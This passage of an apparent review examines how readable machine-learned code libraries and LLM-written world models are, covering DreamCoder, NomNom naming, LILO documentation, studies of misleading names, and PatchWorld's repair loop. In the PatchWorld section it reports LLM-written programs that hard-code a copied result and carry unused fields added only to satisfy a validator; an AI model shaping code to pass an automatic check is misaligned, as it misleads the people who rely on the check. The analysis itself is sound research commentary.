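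The two systems were DreamCoder and LibT5, which kept DreamCoder's method of learning a library but replaced its search with CodeT5, a language model trained on code. LibT5 produced more functions than DreamCoder in every environment.

| Environment | Functions from DreamCoder | Functions from LibT5 |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 17 | 27 |
| Asterix | 4 | 8 |
| Space Invaders | 15 | 23 |

In the maze, DreamCoder's library was deep. One of its functions, `f10`, uses seven functions learned earlier, so understanding it completely means reading eight definitions. LibT5's maze library was flatter, but more of its functions did nearly the same thing. Eberhardinger and colleagues suggest that the language model wrote many programs with the same meaning but different wording, and that the system then extracted a separate function from each version. In Space Invaders, LibT5 had the deeper library, so depth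 does not depend only on the system.

In a deep library, the reader has to follow a chain of definitions and remember what each one passes to the next. In a library with near-duplicates, each definition may be quick to read, but the reader has to work out whether similar functions behave differently. A library of 27 functions has 351 possible pairs, compared with 136 for a library of 17. Most pairs are obviously different, but someone looking for every function that checks for a wall can't stop at the first one.

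Near-duplicates also make editing riskier, because someone who corrects one copy may not know another exists. Editing a shared function can have unintended effects elsewhere. If PoE-World's constraints for the platform and the conveyor belt called the same function, someone who changed it to fix the platform would also change the conveyor belt. But an error common to both would need only one correction.

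The top level of a deep library can reveal little about what a program does. Eberhardinger and colleagues print one maze program, which imitates 24 of the agent's steps, in two forms. With the library, it is a single call to the function `f5`, whose inputs are the map, two coordinates, and an object that depends on the agent's direction. With the definitions written out, it takes 13 lines. `f5` checks a square and passes the result to `f4`, which looks up another square and calls `f3`, and so on down to `f0`. Only `f0` contains an action. It compares two objects and makes the agent turn left if they are the same and go forward otherwise.

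None of this is visible in the call to `f5`, so a reader who wants to predict the agent's next action must read six definitions. The intermediate functions don't correspond to anything a person would call a concept. For instance, `f3` checks whether an object is an empty square and whether another condition holds, then passes the answer on. The program also checks one square twice, in `f4` and again in `f1`, which is easy to miss because the checks are in different functions. Eberhardinger and colleagues built a display that lists each function call and highlights the squares it uses, which may make such a chain easier to follow, but they don't report testing it with readers.

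A library does not always simplify even the top-level program. In Space Invaders, LibT5 wrote more complicated programs than CodeT5, which had no library, because LibT5 used library functions even where primitives would have been easier. LibT5 also imitated the agent less well than CodeT5 did. In Ellis and colleagues' work on DreamCoder, however, systems with deeper libraries solved more problems across the fields studied (a correlation of 0.79). Researchers who build these systems to solve problems therefore have good reason to favor deep libraries, whatever the effect on readers.

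### Functions for past and future problems

DreamCoder and Stitch choose functions that shorten programs they have already seen. People seem to think ahead. In *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to build a series of black-and-white patterns on a 10 × 10 grid. Participants combined a few basic shapes with seven operations, such as adding, overlapping and reflecting. They could save any pattern they made as a "helper" and use it in later puzzles.

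Thirty people worked through 14 patterns, each of which could be built by extending an earlier one. Choosing helpers that compress past solutions is a good strategy for these patterns. The other 30 people worked through 16 patterns in groups of four. The patterns in each group shared a hidden part, and a solution that used this part was never longer than one that built on another pattern in the group. Saving the shared part after the first pattern would make the next three easier, but at that point a person can't tell from past solutions that this part is more useful than any other.

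The researchers then measured how much the most common helpers would shorten the solutions to all the patterns, including those still to come. In the sequential series, people's helpers did about as well as those of a DreamCoder-style model that compressed past solutions, and both were close to the best possible choice. In the grouped series, people's helpers were again close to the best and did better than the model's. They also did better than helpers from an LLM, which the researchers used as a proxy for a general preference for regular shapes.

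These results support the view that people choose helpers partly for expected use, but they don't show how people judge that use. Hernandez Cano and colleagues pooled the helpers that participants created most often, which removes individual mistakes and may make the group look better than its typical member. They did not build a model that predicts future patterns and compare its choices with people's. An LLM also may not share human taste in shapes, so some of the advantage might come from preferences it lacks. Hernandez Cano and colleagues cite earlier work by Tian and colleagues (2020), in which a DreamCoder-style model explained only part of how people reuse what they have learned and needed further assumptions, such as a preference for efficient movement.

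Helpers shortened people's solutions to an average of 3.9 steps per pattern in the sequential series and 4.5 in the grouped one, whereas solutions built from the basic shapes alone would have taken 8.6 and 9.6. The number of steps stayed roughly constant even as the patterns became more complex. This is good evidence that people can work well with a growing library when they have built it themselves. They had made each helper for a reason and could see the pattern it produced. Someone reading a library that DreamCoder learned has neither advantage, and the experiment did not test people on helpers made by anyone else.

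The difference between past and expected use could matter for a world model that someone has to maintain. Suppose an agent has visited only rooms with one door and one key. A programmer who expected colored doors later might write a function `opens(key, door)` straight away, to give the new rule an obvious place. A system that compresses past code would leave the test where it is, because the test is used only once. After a dozen rooms, it might extract a function that combines the door test with part of the wall test, because the two always appear together. That function would shorten the code but be awkward to change when the first colored door appeared.

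### When a library should help a reader

Named concepts slowed people down in the rule-set experiments by Lage and colleagues, where every concept was new to the reader and appeared only a few times. The token example suggests that these are poor conditions for a library. A library should help more if it has few functions, the reader meets each one often, and they match ideas the reader already has. It should hurt if the reader needs only one program, if most functions are unfamiliar, or if understanding one function means reading many others.

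By this reasoning, library learning should affect the two models of Montezuma's Revenge very differently. WorldCoder's is too short to contain much repetition, so most of its possible library functions would be used only two or three times. PoE-World's has hundreds of small, similar programs. Suppose that 300 programs of 12 lines each share a 5-line test for contact between two objects, and that a one-line call can replace it. The total would fall from 3,600 lines to 300 × 8 + 5 = 2,405. A reader would soon memorize the test, and anyone who has played the game already understands "touching". The rewritten model would still have 300 programs, though, and the library would not simplify how their weights combine.

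Whether a library is worth learning depends as much on the reader's task as on the model. Someone who wants to predict one movement of the skull has to learn the functions that rule uses, and may never need them again. A person maintaining the whole model, or several models for similar games that share a library, can keep using those functions for months. DreamCoder's list-processing library had around 20 functions, which a regular user could plausibly learn. But if the system goes on learning, it may add functions and rewrite old programs to use them. After a few rounds, a returning reader may find that a program they had understood now calls functions they have never seen.

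## Names and comments on machine-invented functions

Programmers usually name a function after what it does, but library-learning systems need only a unique label so the computer can find the definition. DreamCoder and Stitch add a function only because it shortens a set of programs and give it a name like `f1` or `fn_42`, so a reader has to work out its purpose from the code.

DreamCoder's sorting program uses one learned function that looks like this in Python, with placeholder names:

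```python
def g2(x1):
    def g3(x2):
        def g4(x3):
            return x2 < x3
        return len(list(filter(g4, x1))) == 0
    return list(filter(g3, x1))[0]
```

The innermost function, `g4`, tests whether x3 is larger than x2. `g3` uses this test to collect every number in the list that is larger than x2, and returns True if there are none. `g2` keeps the numbers that pass `g3` and returns the first. In [2, 7, 1], 2 and 1 fail because 7 is larger, so `g2` returns 7. `g2` finds the largest number in a list, which a Python programmer would write as `max(x1)`.

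A good name would save much of this work, but only if it is accurate. Running the program doesn't check that, because Python would run the function in exactly the same way if someone named it `smallest`.

### Choosing a name and checking it

*Generative Explanations for Program Synthesizers* (Nazari, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2024) presents NomNom, a system that names the functions in DreamCoder's programs. Showing the code directly to an LLM worked badly. For example, GPT-3.5 suggested the name `getFirstItemMinThanArgumentValue` for `g2`. But when the researchers rewrote `g2` and the function that calls it in conventional Python, using `max` and `sorted`, the LLM named every function in the program accurately. The task was simple, so the code's unusual style seems to have caused the trouble.

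NomNom gives the LLM more information and then tests its answer:

1. It runs the program on the examples used to synthesize it, and records what goes into and comes out of each function. For `g2`, one record is that [2, 7, 1] gives 7.
2. It shows an LLM the function's code, the types of its inputs and outputs, and these records, and asks for a name.
3. It gives a second LLM only the name and the types, and asks for a function to match.
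4. It puts the new function into the program in place of the old one. If the program still gives the right output for every original example, NomNom keeps the name. Otherwise it tries again, up to 20 times.

The system names the lowest-level functions first, so that their names can help with the functions that call them.

Nazari and colleagues tested the method on 344 functions in 144 programs, after setting aside eight programs that they themselves couldn't explain. The LLM's names were accurate 24% of the time when it was given only the code and 60% when it was also given the records. Adding the check raised accuracy to 82%, but only 42% of the functions received a name that passed on a single attempt. With repeated attempts, NomNom named 76% of the functions, and 79% of those names were accurate.

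"Accurate" here means that the name was spelled much like a reference name the researchers had written. This measure rejected `countElementsMatchingValue` because the reference was `countOccurrencesOfK`, so it probably undercounts good names. By the same measure, the check made many mistakes. In one run with a single attempt per function, it approved 141 names, of which 25 didn't match the reference, and rejected 82 names that did.

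A bad name can pass the check because the check covers only the recorded examples. `findLargestElement` passed for `g2`, even though the second LLM's version starts its search from zero and so returns 0 for [−3, −5], where `g2` returns −3. That name was right, but a wrong one could pass in the same way.

The program for reversing a list is an extreme case. One of its functions adds 1 to a number and takes the remainder after division by 3, and NomNom accurately named it `addOneModThree`. But the program applies this function to an empty list, so it never runs. Any function of the right type could replace it without changing the output, so the check couldn't have ruled out a wrong name. Even the accurate name might confuse a reader, because reversing a list doesn't require arithmetic.

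A world model would pose the same problem. Suppose someone moved the grid program's wall and door tests into a function called `blocked`. An LLM given only this name and a description of the grid might write a function that also stops the agent at the grid's edge. If the agent had never tried to leave the grid, both versions would fit every recorded move, and the name would pass. A reader who relied on the name could wrongly assume the original program stops the agent at the edge.

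### What students understood

Nazari and colleagues also tested the names on 36 students who knew Python, with 18 in each of two studies. The first study used four DreamCoder programs, one each for sorting a list, checking whether a list contained a 5, extracting a list's second and third elements, and reversing a list. Each student saw two programs with names from an LLM given only the code, and two with names from NomNom. The table gives some examples.

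| What the function does | LLM that saw only the code | NomNom |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the largest number | `getLowestUnusedValue` | `getLargestElement` |
| Finds the n-th smallest number | `getHighestValueInList` | `getOrderedElement` |
| Sorts the list | `findMaxElementIndex` | `sortList` |
| Counts how often a value occurs | `summationFunc` | `countOccurrences` |
| Tests whether a value occurs | `filterPositiveNumbers` | `hasAtLeastOneOccurrence` |
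| Tests whether the list contains a 5 | `isOddIntList` | `hasFiveInList` |

Students first explained what each function did, then described step by step how the program handled a particular input. They scored 18% with the baseline names and 76% with NomNom's. On most questions, nobody who saw the baseline names answered correctly.

When a function's name was misleading, some students skipped the question. Others noticed that the name didn't fit but trusted it anyway. A third group ignored the name and tried to work out what the function did from its code, but none succeeded except on the program that extracts two elements. These students had passed a short Python test and, in the researchers' judgment, examined the programs critically. Noticing that a name was wrong was therefore not enough to understand the function.

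Students who couldn't explain how a function used the one below it often couldn't explain the function above it either. In the program that looks for a 5, the top function calls one that tests whether a value occurs, which calls one that counts occurrences. Someone who believes that the counting function adds numbers, as the name `summationFunc` suggests, will misread the test above it as checking whether a sum is positive. The top function then appears to have nothing to do with finding a 5. Nazari and colleagues describe this effect as anecdotal and did not measure it, but one would expect it when each definition depends on those below it.

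Such errors can spread further in deep libraries. One function that DreamCoder learned for the maze depends on seven others. If each of the eight names had an independent 79% chance of being good, the chance that all eight were good would be 0.79⁸, or about 15%. Real errors may not be independent, and a reader may not need every name, but a naming method that is right most of the time can still leave most deep functions depending on at least one badly named function.

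In the second study, 18 other students rated the names. On a scale from 0 (inappropriate) to 1 (appropriate), the baseline names averaged 0.11 and NomNom's averaged 0.89. These students could see the recorded inputs and outputs, and most just checked whether the name fitted them. So their ratings are good evidence that the names were accurate, but weaker evidence that the names helped anyone understand the code.

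The comprehension scores have a related weakness, because a student who must explain what a function does can get most of the answer from a name like `getLargestElement`. Describing an execution from names alone is harder, but some students who didn't understand the code guessed from the names how its functions fitted together. Others said they still had to work to confirm what a good name suggested. So a score of 76% may overstate how well the students could have found an error in the code or changed it safely.

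### Good names, bad names and placeholders

The first study compared good names with bad ones. For the 12 functions it asked about, Nazari and colleagues judged four baseline names nonsensical and eight misleading. No student saw the programs with neutral placeholders such as `g1` and `g2`, which is how DreamCoder's functions normally appear in Python. The study therefore can't show how much of the difference between 18% and 76% came from good names helping and how much from bad names hurting. Most of it would be harm from bad names if students would have scored 60% with placeholders, but nearly all of it would be help from good names if they would have scored 20%.

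*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) reports an experiment on ordinary code that did include uninformative names. In it, 50 computer science undergraduates predicted the output of Python and JavaScript functions of fewer than 15 lines. The table shows how often they were right, grouped by their self-reported experience.

| Names in the code | All | Beginners | Intermediate | Experts |
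|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.5% | 34.2% | 45.1% | 40.5% |
| Uninformative | 38.7% | 26.7% | 43.1% | 44.0% |
| Misleading | 38.0% | 26.3% | 37.5% | 55.6% |

Overall, removing the information in the names lowered scores by less than two percentage points, and misleading names lowered them by less than one point more. Le and colleagues suggest that experts relied more on the structure of the code than on its names. But the experts were undergraduates too, and 55.6% could represent as few as five correct answers out of nine, so their apparent improvement with misleading names may be due to chance. The drop among beginners is more plausible, since they have less knowledge of code to rely on.

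The small overall effect is consistent with the results from NomNom because the tasks were different. Someone predicting an output can follow each operation without knowing what the function is for, whereas the students in NomNom had to explain its purpose. DreamCoder's unusual code also makes the purpose harder to recover. Readers of a world model face both kinds of task. Placeholder names might be a small problem for someone predicting the next state by hand but a much larger one for someone trying to state a general rule.

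Misleading names can be worse than meaningless ones. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) describes an experiment by Avidan and Feitelson that used six real functions from utility libraries. The developers' own variable names, though presumably not meant to mislead, misled readers so badly that consecutive letters of the alphabet would have served them better. Misleading names are therefore likely to account for some of the low score in Nazari and colleagues' first study, although an experiment on variable names in ordinary code can't show how much.

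### Language models as readers

LLMs can also have difficulty writing programs with unnamed functions. *LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) combines an LLM that solves programming problems with Stitch, which compresses the solutions into a library of functions that the LLM can use in later solutions. In a documentation step, another LLM is given examples of how programs use a function and writes a name and a short description for it.

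The table shows the average share of test problems that the LLM solved over three runs, before the researchers added a conventional search for programs.

| Problems | No library | Unnamed library | Documented library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing text | 76.1% | 53.2% | 62.9% |
| Questions about simple scenes | 88.7% | 85.8% | 88.0% |
| Drawing | 32.1% | 21.0% | 21.0% |

Grand and colleagues report that adding the unnamed library lowered the LLM's performance by 30.6 percentage points for editing text, 2.9 for scenes and 11.1 for drawing. The 30.6 figure matches the difference between the best runs, while the averages differ by 22.9 points. Documentation recovered 9.7 points for text and 2.3 for scenes, but none for drawing. Even with documentation, the LLM never did better on average than it had without a library. The drawing results varied so much between runs that the loss could be chance,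 so the clearest evidence comes from editing text.

Some of the names would probably help a person. Stitch's `fn_42` matches "a", "e", "i", "o" or "u", and the documentation step named it `vowel_regex` (a regex is a pattern for matching text). Other functions are much harder to read without help:

```
fn_43 = (λ (λ (λ (flatten (map
  (λ (if (match $1 $0) $2 $0)) (split empty_string $2))))))
```

Stitch doesn't name a function's inputs either. It writes `$0` for the input of the innermost enclosing function, `$1` for the input of the next one out, and so on, so the same symbol can have different meanings in one definition. The function above splits a text into characters, replaces each one that matches a pattern, and joins the results. The first `$2` is the replacement, and the second is the whole text.

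The documentation step gave one invented function the reasonable name `replace_substr`. According to the generated description, the function replaces the substring `$1` in the full string `$0`. But in Grand and colleagues' printed examples, the second input is the replacement and the third is the substring to be replaced. A reader who counts the inputs from zero and follows the description to change every "d" into a "y" would instead change every "y" into a "d". The program would run correctly with or without the description.

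Documentation errors can also spread from one function to the next, because the LLM is given its earlier descriptions when it writes new ones. For example, it correctly described one drawing function as increasing an angle at each step, then reused the idea for other functions, where it was ambiguous or wrong. NomNom also builds on earlier names, but only after testing them. LILO has no such test, and Nazari and colleagues leave checking longer comments to future work.

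The LLMs in these experiments, Codex, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now old. More recent papers have found similar weaknesses, though some of the models they tested are about as old. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) gave several LLMs, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, the same code with its original names, with placeholders, and with names from an unrelated program. Performance generally fell as the names became less informative, and misleading names often moved the answers toward what the names suggested. Special instructions and further training did not remove this effect, but it was smaller when the models could infer the answer from nearby code without the name.

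*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), a case study of a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, found that the model kept wrong but plausible names when it turned deliberately scrambled code back into readable code. The effect of names depends on the task for LLMs as well. *When Names Disappear* (2025) found that removing names strongly impaired LLMs' summaries of what code was for.

These results can't replace tests with people, because an LLM has seen a lot of code with conventional names and may depend on such names more or less than a person does. But the results matter for deciding who should name a world model's functions. If an LLM names a function partly from the names already in the function's code, one bad name can lead to others, and a person reading the finished program may see names that are consistent with each other but all wrong.

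### Comments and confidence

A comment has room for conditions and exceptions that don't fit in a name, so it might help more. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on this with 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers. An assertion is a line of code that stops the program if a stated condition is false. Participants saw short functions, each with an LLM-written assertion about its output, and judged whether the assertion was correct.

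One function returned the elements common to two lists, sorted and without duplicates. The correct assertion tested all of these properties. The incorrect one looked similar, but failed on some correct outputs when the first list contained the same element twice. Of the participants who saw the correct assertion, 92% recognized that it was correct. Only 10% of those who saw the incorrect one noticed that it was wrong.

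Across all 26 functions, participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions and rejected 49% of the incorrect ones. Guessing would have done about as well on the incorrect ones. Their confidence was close to 4 out of 5 for both kinds of assertion. Rejecting an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, and wrongly accepting one took 97.

Some assertions had no comment. Others had a comment that matched the assertion exactly, was too strict, left out a condition, or was wrong in both directions. Exact comments did not significantly improve accuracy over no comment, although they added about 20 seconds to participants' time. The experiment could have missed a modest benefit because each type of comment received only about 144 answers. In a simple comparison of two types, the margin of error would be roughly 11 percentage points.

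Comments that left out a condition were the most harmful. Participants were significantly less accurate with them than with exact comments. Their accuracy was 54.3%, compared with 62.7% when there was no comment, but Kaufman and colleagues describe that difference as anecdotal. Confidence showed a statistically significant increase, from 3.99 without a comment to 4.25 with an incomplete one.

A follow-up study, in which ten programmers described their thinking aloud, suggests a reason. In 31 of 50 answers, they read the English description or comment first and then used the code to confirm what they expected. An incomplete comment is easy to confirm this way because everything it mentions is in the code. If the grid program had the comment "walls block the agent", for example, a reader who checked it would find the wall test and might not look for another condition that stops the agent.

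The experiment covered comments on one- or two-line assertions, so its percentages don't apply to whole world models. But synthesized world models also contain misleading comments, such as those on WorldCoder's obstacle check for MiniGrid and PoE-World's platform constraint. A person who judged these models by their comments could become more confident without understanding them any better.

### Whether labels create the appearance of understanding

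*Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that symbolic models owe much of their apparent clarity to their labels. Its example is a model in which the season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler. Either of these can make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. The model seems easy to understand, but replacing its labels with random strings would make it look far less clear without changing its predictions.

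The post argues that interpreting a model means connecting its internal parts to things in the world. Labeling a node "tree" does not make that connection, since someone would still have to check that the node tracks trees, as they would for a neuron in a neural network. On this view, a label can be worse than none, because it makes people feel they know what the node means.

The grid program offers a small test of the argument. Without its labels, it looks like this:

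```python
A = {(1, 0), (1, 2)}
B, C = (0, 2), (1, 1)
D = {"p": (0, -1), "q": (0, 1), "r": (-1, 0), "s": (1, 0)}
def f1(v0, v1):
    v2, v3, v4 = v0
    v5, v6 = D[v1]
    v7 = (v2 + v5, v3 + v6)
    if v7 in A:
        return v0
    if v7 == C and not v4:
        return v0
    if v7 == B:
        v4 = True
    return (v7[0], v7[1], v4)
```

A patient reader can still predict every output. They can also work out that something moves one square at a time, can't enter two of the squares, and can enter a third only after visiting a fourth. But they can't tell that the third square holds a door and the fourth a key, rather than a turnstile and a ticket machine, or a bridge and the switch that lowers it. They would need to know this to decide whether the program is right about a real room.

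The post is therefore right about the connection to the world, but readers can learn a good deal from the program's structure without any labels. One reply makes a similar point about size. A model with 5 unlabeled parameters is easier to understand than one with 5,000, though the difference between a trillion and a quadrillion may hardly matter.

The experiments with human readers fit this division. Undergraduates predicting outputs did only slightly worse when the code had uninformative names, so they can't have depended heavily on labels for that task. In NomNom, students did very badly at explaining functions with misleading or nonsensical names, which supports the post's warning about false labels better than its claim about missing ones.

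Another objection is that labels often come with the data, which is true of some names in a world model. If the environment reports whether the agent holds a key, someone can check the name `has_key` against that report. An invented function has no such source outside the program. For example, nothing in the maze data corresponds to DreamCoder's `f3`, so a name for it can only summarize its code.

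Other participants in the discussion disagree about whether large symbolic models can be understood at all. One cites the Unity game engine, Pixar's rendering software RenderMan and the epidemic simulator GLEAMviz as large models of parts of the world that are far more interpretable than learned neural models, even if no single person could understand all of any one of them. The same participant concedes that program synthesis was still at a very early stage in producing anything similar.

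The evidence on names supports part of this reply. GPT-3.5 named DreamCoder's functions correctly once they were in conventional Python, so clear names seem easier to find for code with a familiar structure, which human-written code more often has. But people also choose inaccurate names, as the utility libraries in Avidan and Feitelson's experiment show. People who work on a simulator can also ask a colleague what an odd name means, while a newcomer to a learned library has nobody to ask why the system invented `fn_43` and has to compare its name with its definition and the programs that use it.

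## Code written and repaired by language models

An LLM that writes a world model usually produces ordinary Python with descriptive names, so its code looks more familiar than code with names like DreamCoder's `f3` or Stitch's `fn_43`. But the first version rarely predicts everything correctly, and in many systems the LLM revises it several times. The revisions make the program more accurate but can also make it harder to read.

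### How counterexample repair works

Counterexample repair changes a program each time an observation contradicts its prediction. PatchWorld, the system that Bai and colleagues built for text environments, works in five steps:

1. The system selects up to 60 recorded transitions. For each type of action, it looks for cases where the action worked and cases where it failed.
2. An LLM receives these examples, a description of the environment and a list of the functions the program must contain. It writes the whole program.
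3. The system runs the program on a second set of recordings and lists every wrong prediction.
4. The LLM receives the program, a summary of the errors and up to 16 of the counterexamples, and writes a complete replacement. It does this several times, which gives several candidates.
5. The system keeps the best candidate if it scores better than the current program, then returns to step 3. It stops when no errors remain, no candidate scores better, or 15 rounds have passed.

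The score, which should be as low as possible, is

score = Σₑ (1 + σ(e)/4)

where e runs over the wrong predictions and σ(e) is a number for how severe each one is. Nothing else counts. Two programs that make the same errors get the same score even if one is twice as long, so a candidate that only makes the code clearer can't replace the current program.

Repair improves predictions. When Bai and colleagues removed it from PatchWorld-Residual, average Token F1 on separate test recordings fell from 0.69 to 0.60, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 72.9% to 65.0%. The benefit depended on the LLM. Repair removed 79% of the errors that Qwen3-Coder-480B's first programs made on the second set of recordings, compared with 71% for Mimo-v2.5 and only 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DeepSeek's first programs made about a third as many errors as Qwen's, so there were fewer to remove, but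 its repaired programs made more errors than Qwen's. None of the three LLMs produced an error-free program for any of the seven environments.

Some systems do not repair their code. *Mind-Studio* describes an optional loop that adds prediction failures to the file describing the game and then has the LLM write a new program from that file instead of patching the old one. The gains varied from one LLM to another and the loop took extra time, so the researchers left it out of their planning experiments.

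### Three repairs to the grid program

The grid program still lets the agent leave the room. Suppose the agent starts at (0, 1) without the key, and three of its moves contradict the model:

| State | Action | Prediction | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, False) | up | (0, −1, False) | the agent stays |
| (0, 1, False) | left | (−1, 1, False) | the agent stays |
| (0, 2, True) | down | (0, 3, True) | the agent stays |

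One rule explains all three failures: the agent can't leave the room. But an LLM that repairs one failure at a time might write an exception for each and put them at the start of the function:

```python
    if state == (0, 0, False) and action == "up":
        return state
    if state == (0, 1, False) and action == "left":
        return state
    if state == (0, 2, True) and action == "down":
        return state
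```

The program now fits every recorded move, and it has grown from 14 lines to 20. But in the real room, this agent could walk into an outer wall in 13 combinations of state and action, and the program still gets ten of them wrong.

One of the ten is nearly the same as the first repair, which applies only to an agent without the key. If the agent returns to (0, 0) with the key, the model again predicts that it can go up. For a trip from there to (2, 0), a breadth-first planner that tries "up" first returns the path up, right, right, down, which goes outside the room and is the same path it found before any repairs. The exceptions can also mislead a reader, who might reasonably conclude from `(0, 0, False)` in the code that the key matters at the edge of the room.

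A refactoring, which rewrites code to improve its structure, can replace the exceptions with the rule. These two lines go after the line that computes `new`:

```python
    if not (0 <= new[0] <= 2 and 0 <= new[1] <= 2):
        return state
```

The program now has 16 lines and gets all 13 cases right. Strictly speaking, a refactoring shouldn't change what a program does. This one keeps the predictions for the recorded moves but changes them for the ten other cases, and the recordings don't show that the new predictions are correct. If the room had an exit on its right side, the general rule would be wrong there and the version with exceptions would be right. Someone who knows the room has to approve the rule, or the agent has to test it by trying those moves.

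PatchWorld's scoring would accept all three exceptions, since each one removes an error without adding any. Bai and colleagues present the second set of recordings as a safeguard against memorized examples, and it does reject patches that break other predictions. But the counterexamples the LLM sees come from the same recordings that decide whether its patch is accepted, so a patch that fixes one recorded case and does nothing else passes. The search stops once no errors remain, so the system never considers the refactoring.

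More data would help, because if the recordings contained many collisions with the outer walls, the general rule would remove all those errors in one round and score better than any single exception. A score that penalized description length as well as errors would also rank the 16-line version above the 20-line one.

### Special cases and unused code in printed programs

Bai and colleagues print the final program for each of their seven environments, but not its earlier versions. Readers can therefore find special cases and unused code in these programs, but usually can't tell whether repair introduced them.

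The clearest special case is in the program for WebShop, a simulated online store. Whatever the agent buys, the program predicts the same confirmation page, with one particular product code and a perfect score of 1.0 hard-coded. The text looks like a copy of a recorded page. The ScienceWorld program contains a list of nine room names and predicts that an agent who looks at one of these rooms is then in it. A rule that used the rooms the agent had already seen would also work in a building with different rooms.

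The one repair that Bai and colleagues describe in detail corrected a rule that was too general. An early Maze program treated any text containing the word "Success" as a sign that the game was over. The game's opening instructions include an example with that word, so the program made wrong predictions from the start. The accepted patch narrowed the test and also kept the record of nearby walls when a move was blocked, which reduced the errors from 127 to 109. The MiniGrid model that WorldCoder produced also has a rule that is too general, which lets a yellow ball open a yellow door. Repair could turn general rules into special cases, but none of the papers on PatchWorld, WorldCoder and Mind-Studio documents an instance.

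Code that does nothing is easier to find. Qwen3-Coder-480B, the paper's default LLM, presumably wrote the printed programs, which include these examples:

| Program | Code | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | An `if` and its `else` both set an object's state to "open" | The test has no effect |
| TextCraft | The same eight lines for describing the inventory appear twice in a row | Deleting the first copy and its test changes no prediction |
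| Maze | To detect a wall on the left, the program searches for three phrases, and two of them contain the third | Two of the three searches have no effect |
| WebShop | The program checks whether "next page" was the last click only if it was never clicked | The branch can never run |
| Wordle | A function named `_is_consistent_with_history` returns True for every input | The check it is named for never happens |

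A reader has to work out that each of these can be ignored. This takes seconds for the identical branches in ScienceWorld, but longer for the WebShop branch, because the reader must compare two conditions and notice that the second can't be true when the first is false. Until then, the code seems to handle two situations differently when it actually handles them the same way.

The five unused fields in the AlfWorld program, which according to a comment are there for the validator, also appear under the same names in the programs for BabyAI, ScienceWorld and WebShop. In ScienceWorld, three functions create or restore them, taking up about 40 of the roughly 300 printed lines, and none of the transition rules reads them. An LLM that writes code to pass an automatic check will add whatever the check requires, and a person reading the code may not know that the check existed.

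Repair also seems to leave comments about earlier fixes in the code. One in the Maze program begins with "Fix:" and explains that moving down should increase x. Two in the ScienceWorld program describe a fix to how it handles room names. These comments refer to an earlier version that the reader has never seen. The Maze comment is still useful, because most people would expect moving down to change y.

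A more serious fault is that a program can store knowledge without applying it. The TextCraft program collects the game's crafting recipes and saves them in two places. When the agent tries to make something, however, the program doesn't use the stored recipes and checks only whether the agent has the ingredients named in its command. It would predict that an agent with one stick can turn it into a diamond, as long as the command says "using 1 stick". The program also contains the game's message for an invalid recipe but never predicts that message. A reader who saw the stored recipes and the message would probably assume that the program checks recipes.

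The agent completed 95.8% of its TextCraft tasks with this program. The game shows the agent which recipes exist, so a sensible agent rarely tries an invalid one, and the missing check seldom matters. This may also be why repair didn't remove the fault, since recordings of a competent agent contain few cases that expose it.

The seven programs show that a program can pass automatic testing while containing duplicated, unreachable and ineffective code. Seven programs from one system can't show how common such code is in LLM-written programs generally. Bai and colleagues warn that such a model "can look interpretable while still encoding wrong rules", and acknowledge that they did no user studies.

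### Errors in self-written, generated and unseen code

The person who reads a synthesized world model usually didn't write it. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) measured how much difference that makes in an experiment with 35 students, academic staff and software developers. They gave each participant three small Java tasks that each required a single method: removing the last line break from a text, converting a percentage into a grade, and calculating an invoice.

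Participants wrote one method themselves and produced another by chatting with an LLM, Qwen3-32B. For a third task, they only read the description. The researchers then inserted errors into all three methods, such as a number off by one or a reversed condition, and asked participants to find them. The task description stayed on the screen, but participants couldn't run the code. They hadn't known this test was coming.

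| Code | Errors found | Share of markings that were wrong | Average time on the task | Estimated time per error found (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-written | 88.5% | 2.4% | 2 min 3 s | 32.5 s (27.0 to 39.3) |
| Generated with the LLM | 80.0% | 3.4% | 2 min 33 s | 41.6 s (34.4 to 50.1) |
| Unseen | 66.9% | 12.7% | 4 min 8 s | 87.2 s (72.2 to 105.2) |

Participants finished about 20% faster with self-written code than with generated code and found 11% more of the errors, a difference of 8.5 percentage points. The statistical model's estimate of the reduction in time per error is 22%, but the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 38%, so this advantage is uncertain. Part of the advantage came from memory. Participants said they had remembered the original code for 59% of the errors they found in self-written code, compared with 34% in generated code.

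The unseen code most resembles a world model synthesized by someone else's system, and here the difference is much larger. Participants missed a third of the errors and took more than twice as long to find each of the others as they did in code they had generated themselves. About one in eight of their markings were on correct code. The unseen methods contained five errors and the others four, which makes the comparison slightly uneven but can't account for a gap this large.

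The experiment mainly compares familiar with unfamiliar code, so the result doesn't show that LLM-written code is harder to read than human-written code. An LLM had written the unseen method for two of the three tasks, and the third unseen method came from a widely used Java library. One participant said that human-written code was easier to understand, but the example they gave was an unseen method that an LLM had written.

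The interviews offer some evidence about style. Eight participants, most of them relatively inexperienced, said the generated code differed from what they had expected because it used compact notation or functions they didn't know, or was too complex and detailed. Ten admitted checking their generated code only superficially. Participants who relied most on the LLM's output, and who copied more of the task description into their requests, took longer to find each error. Oertel and colleagues found this pattern in an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirmation.

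The 66.9% is probably optimistic for readers of a world model. Participants had a correct description of what the method should do, but an environment's rules may not be written down anywhere. Participants also had to read only one method, rather than hundreds of lines with state that changes from step to step. However, readers of a world model can run it, and may have days instead of minutes to understand it.

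### Perfect accuracy and lost games

Each error in that experiment contradicted a description that participants could see. If the description and the program both omit a rule, there is no contradiction to find. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) measured how much worse an agent can perform because of such an omission.

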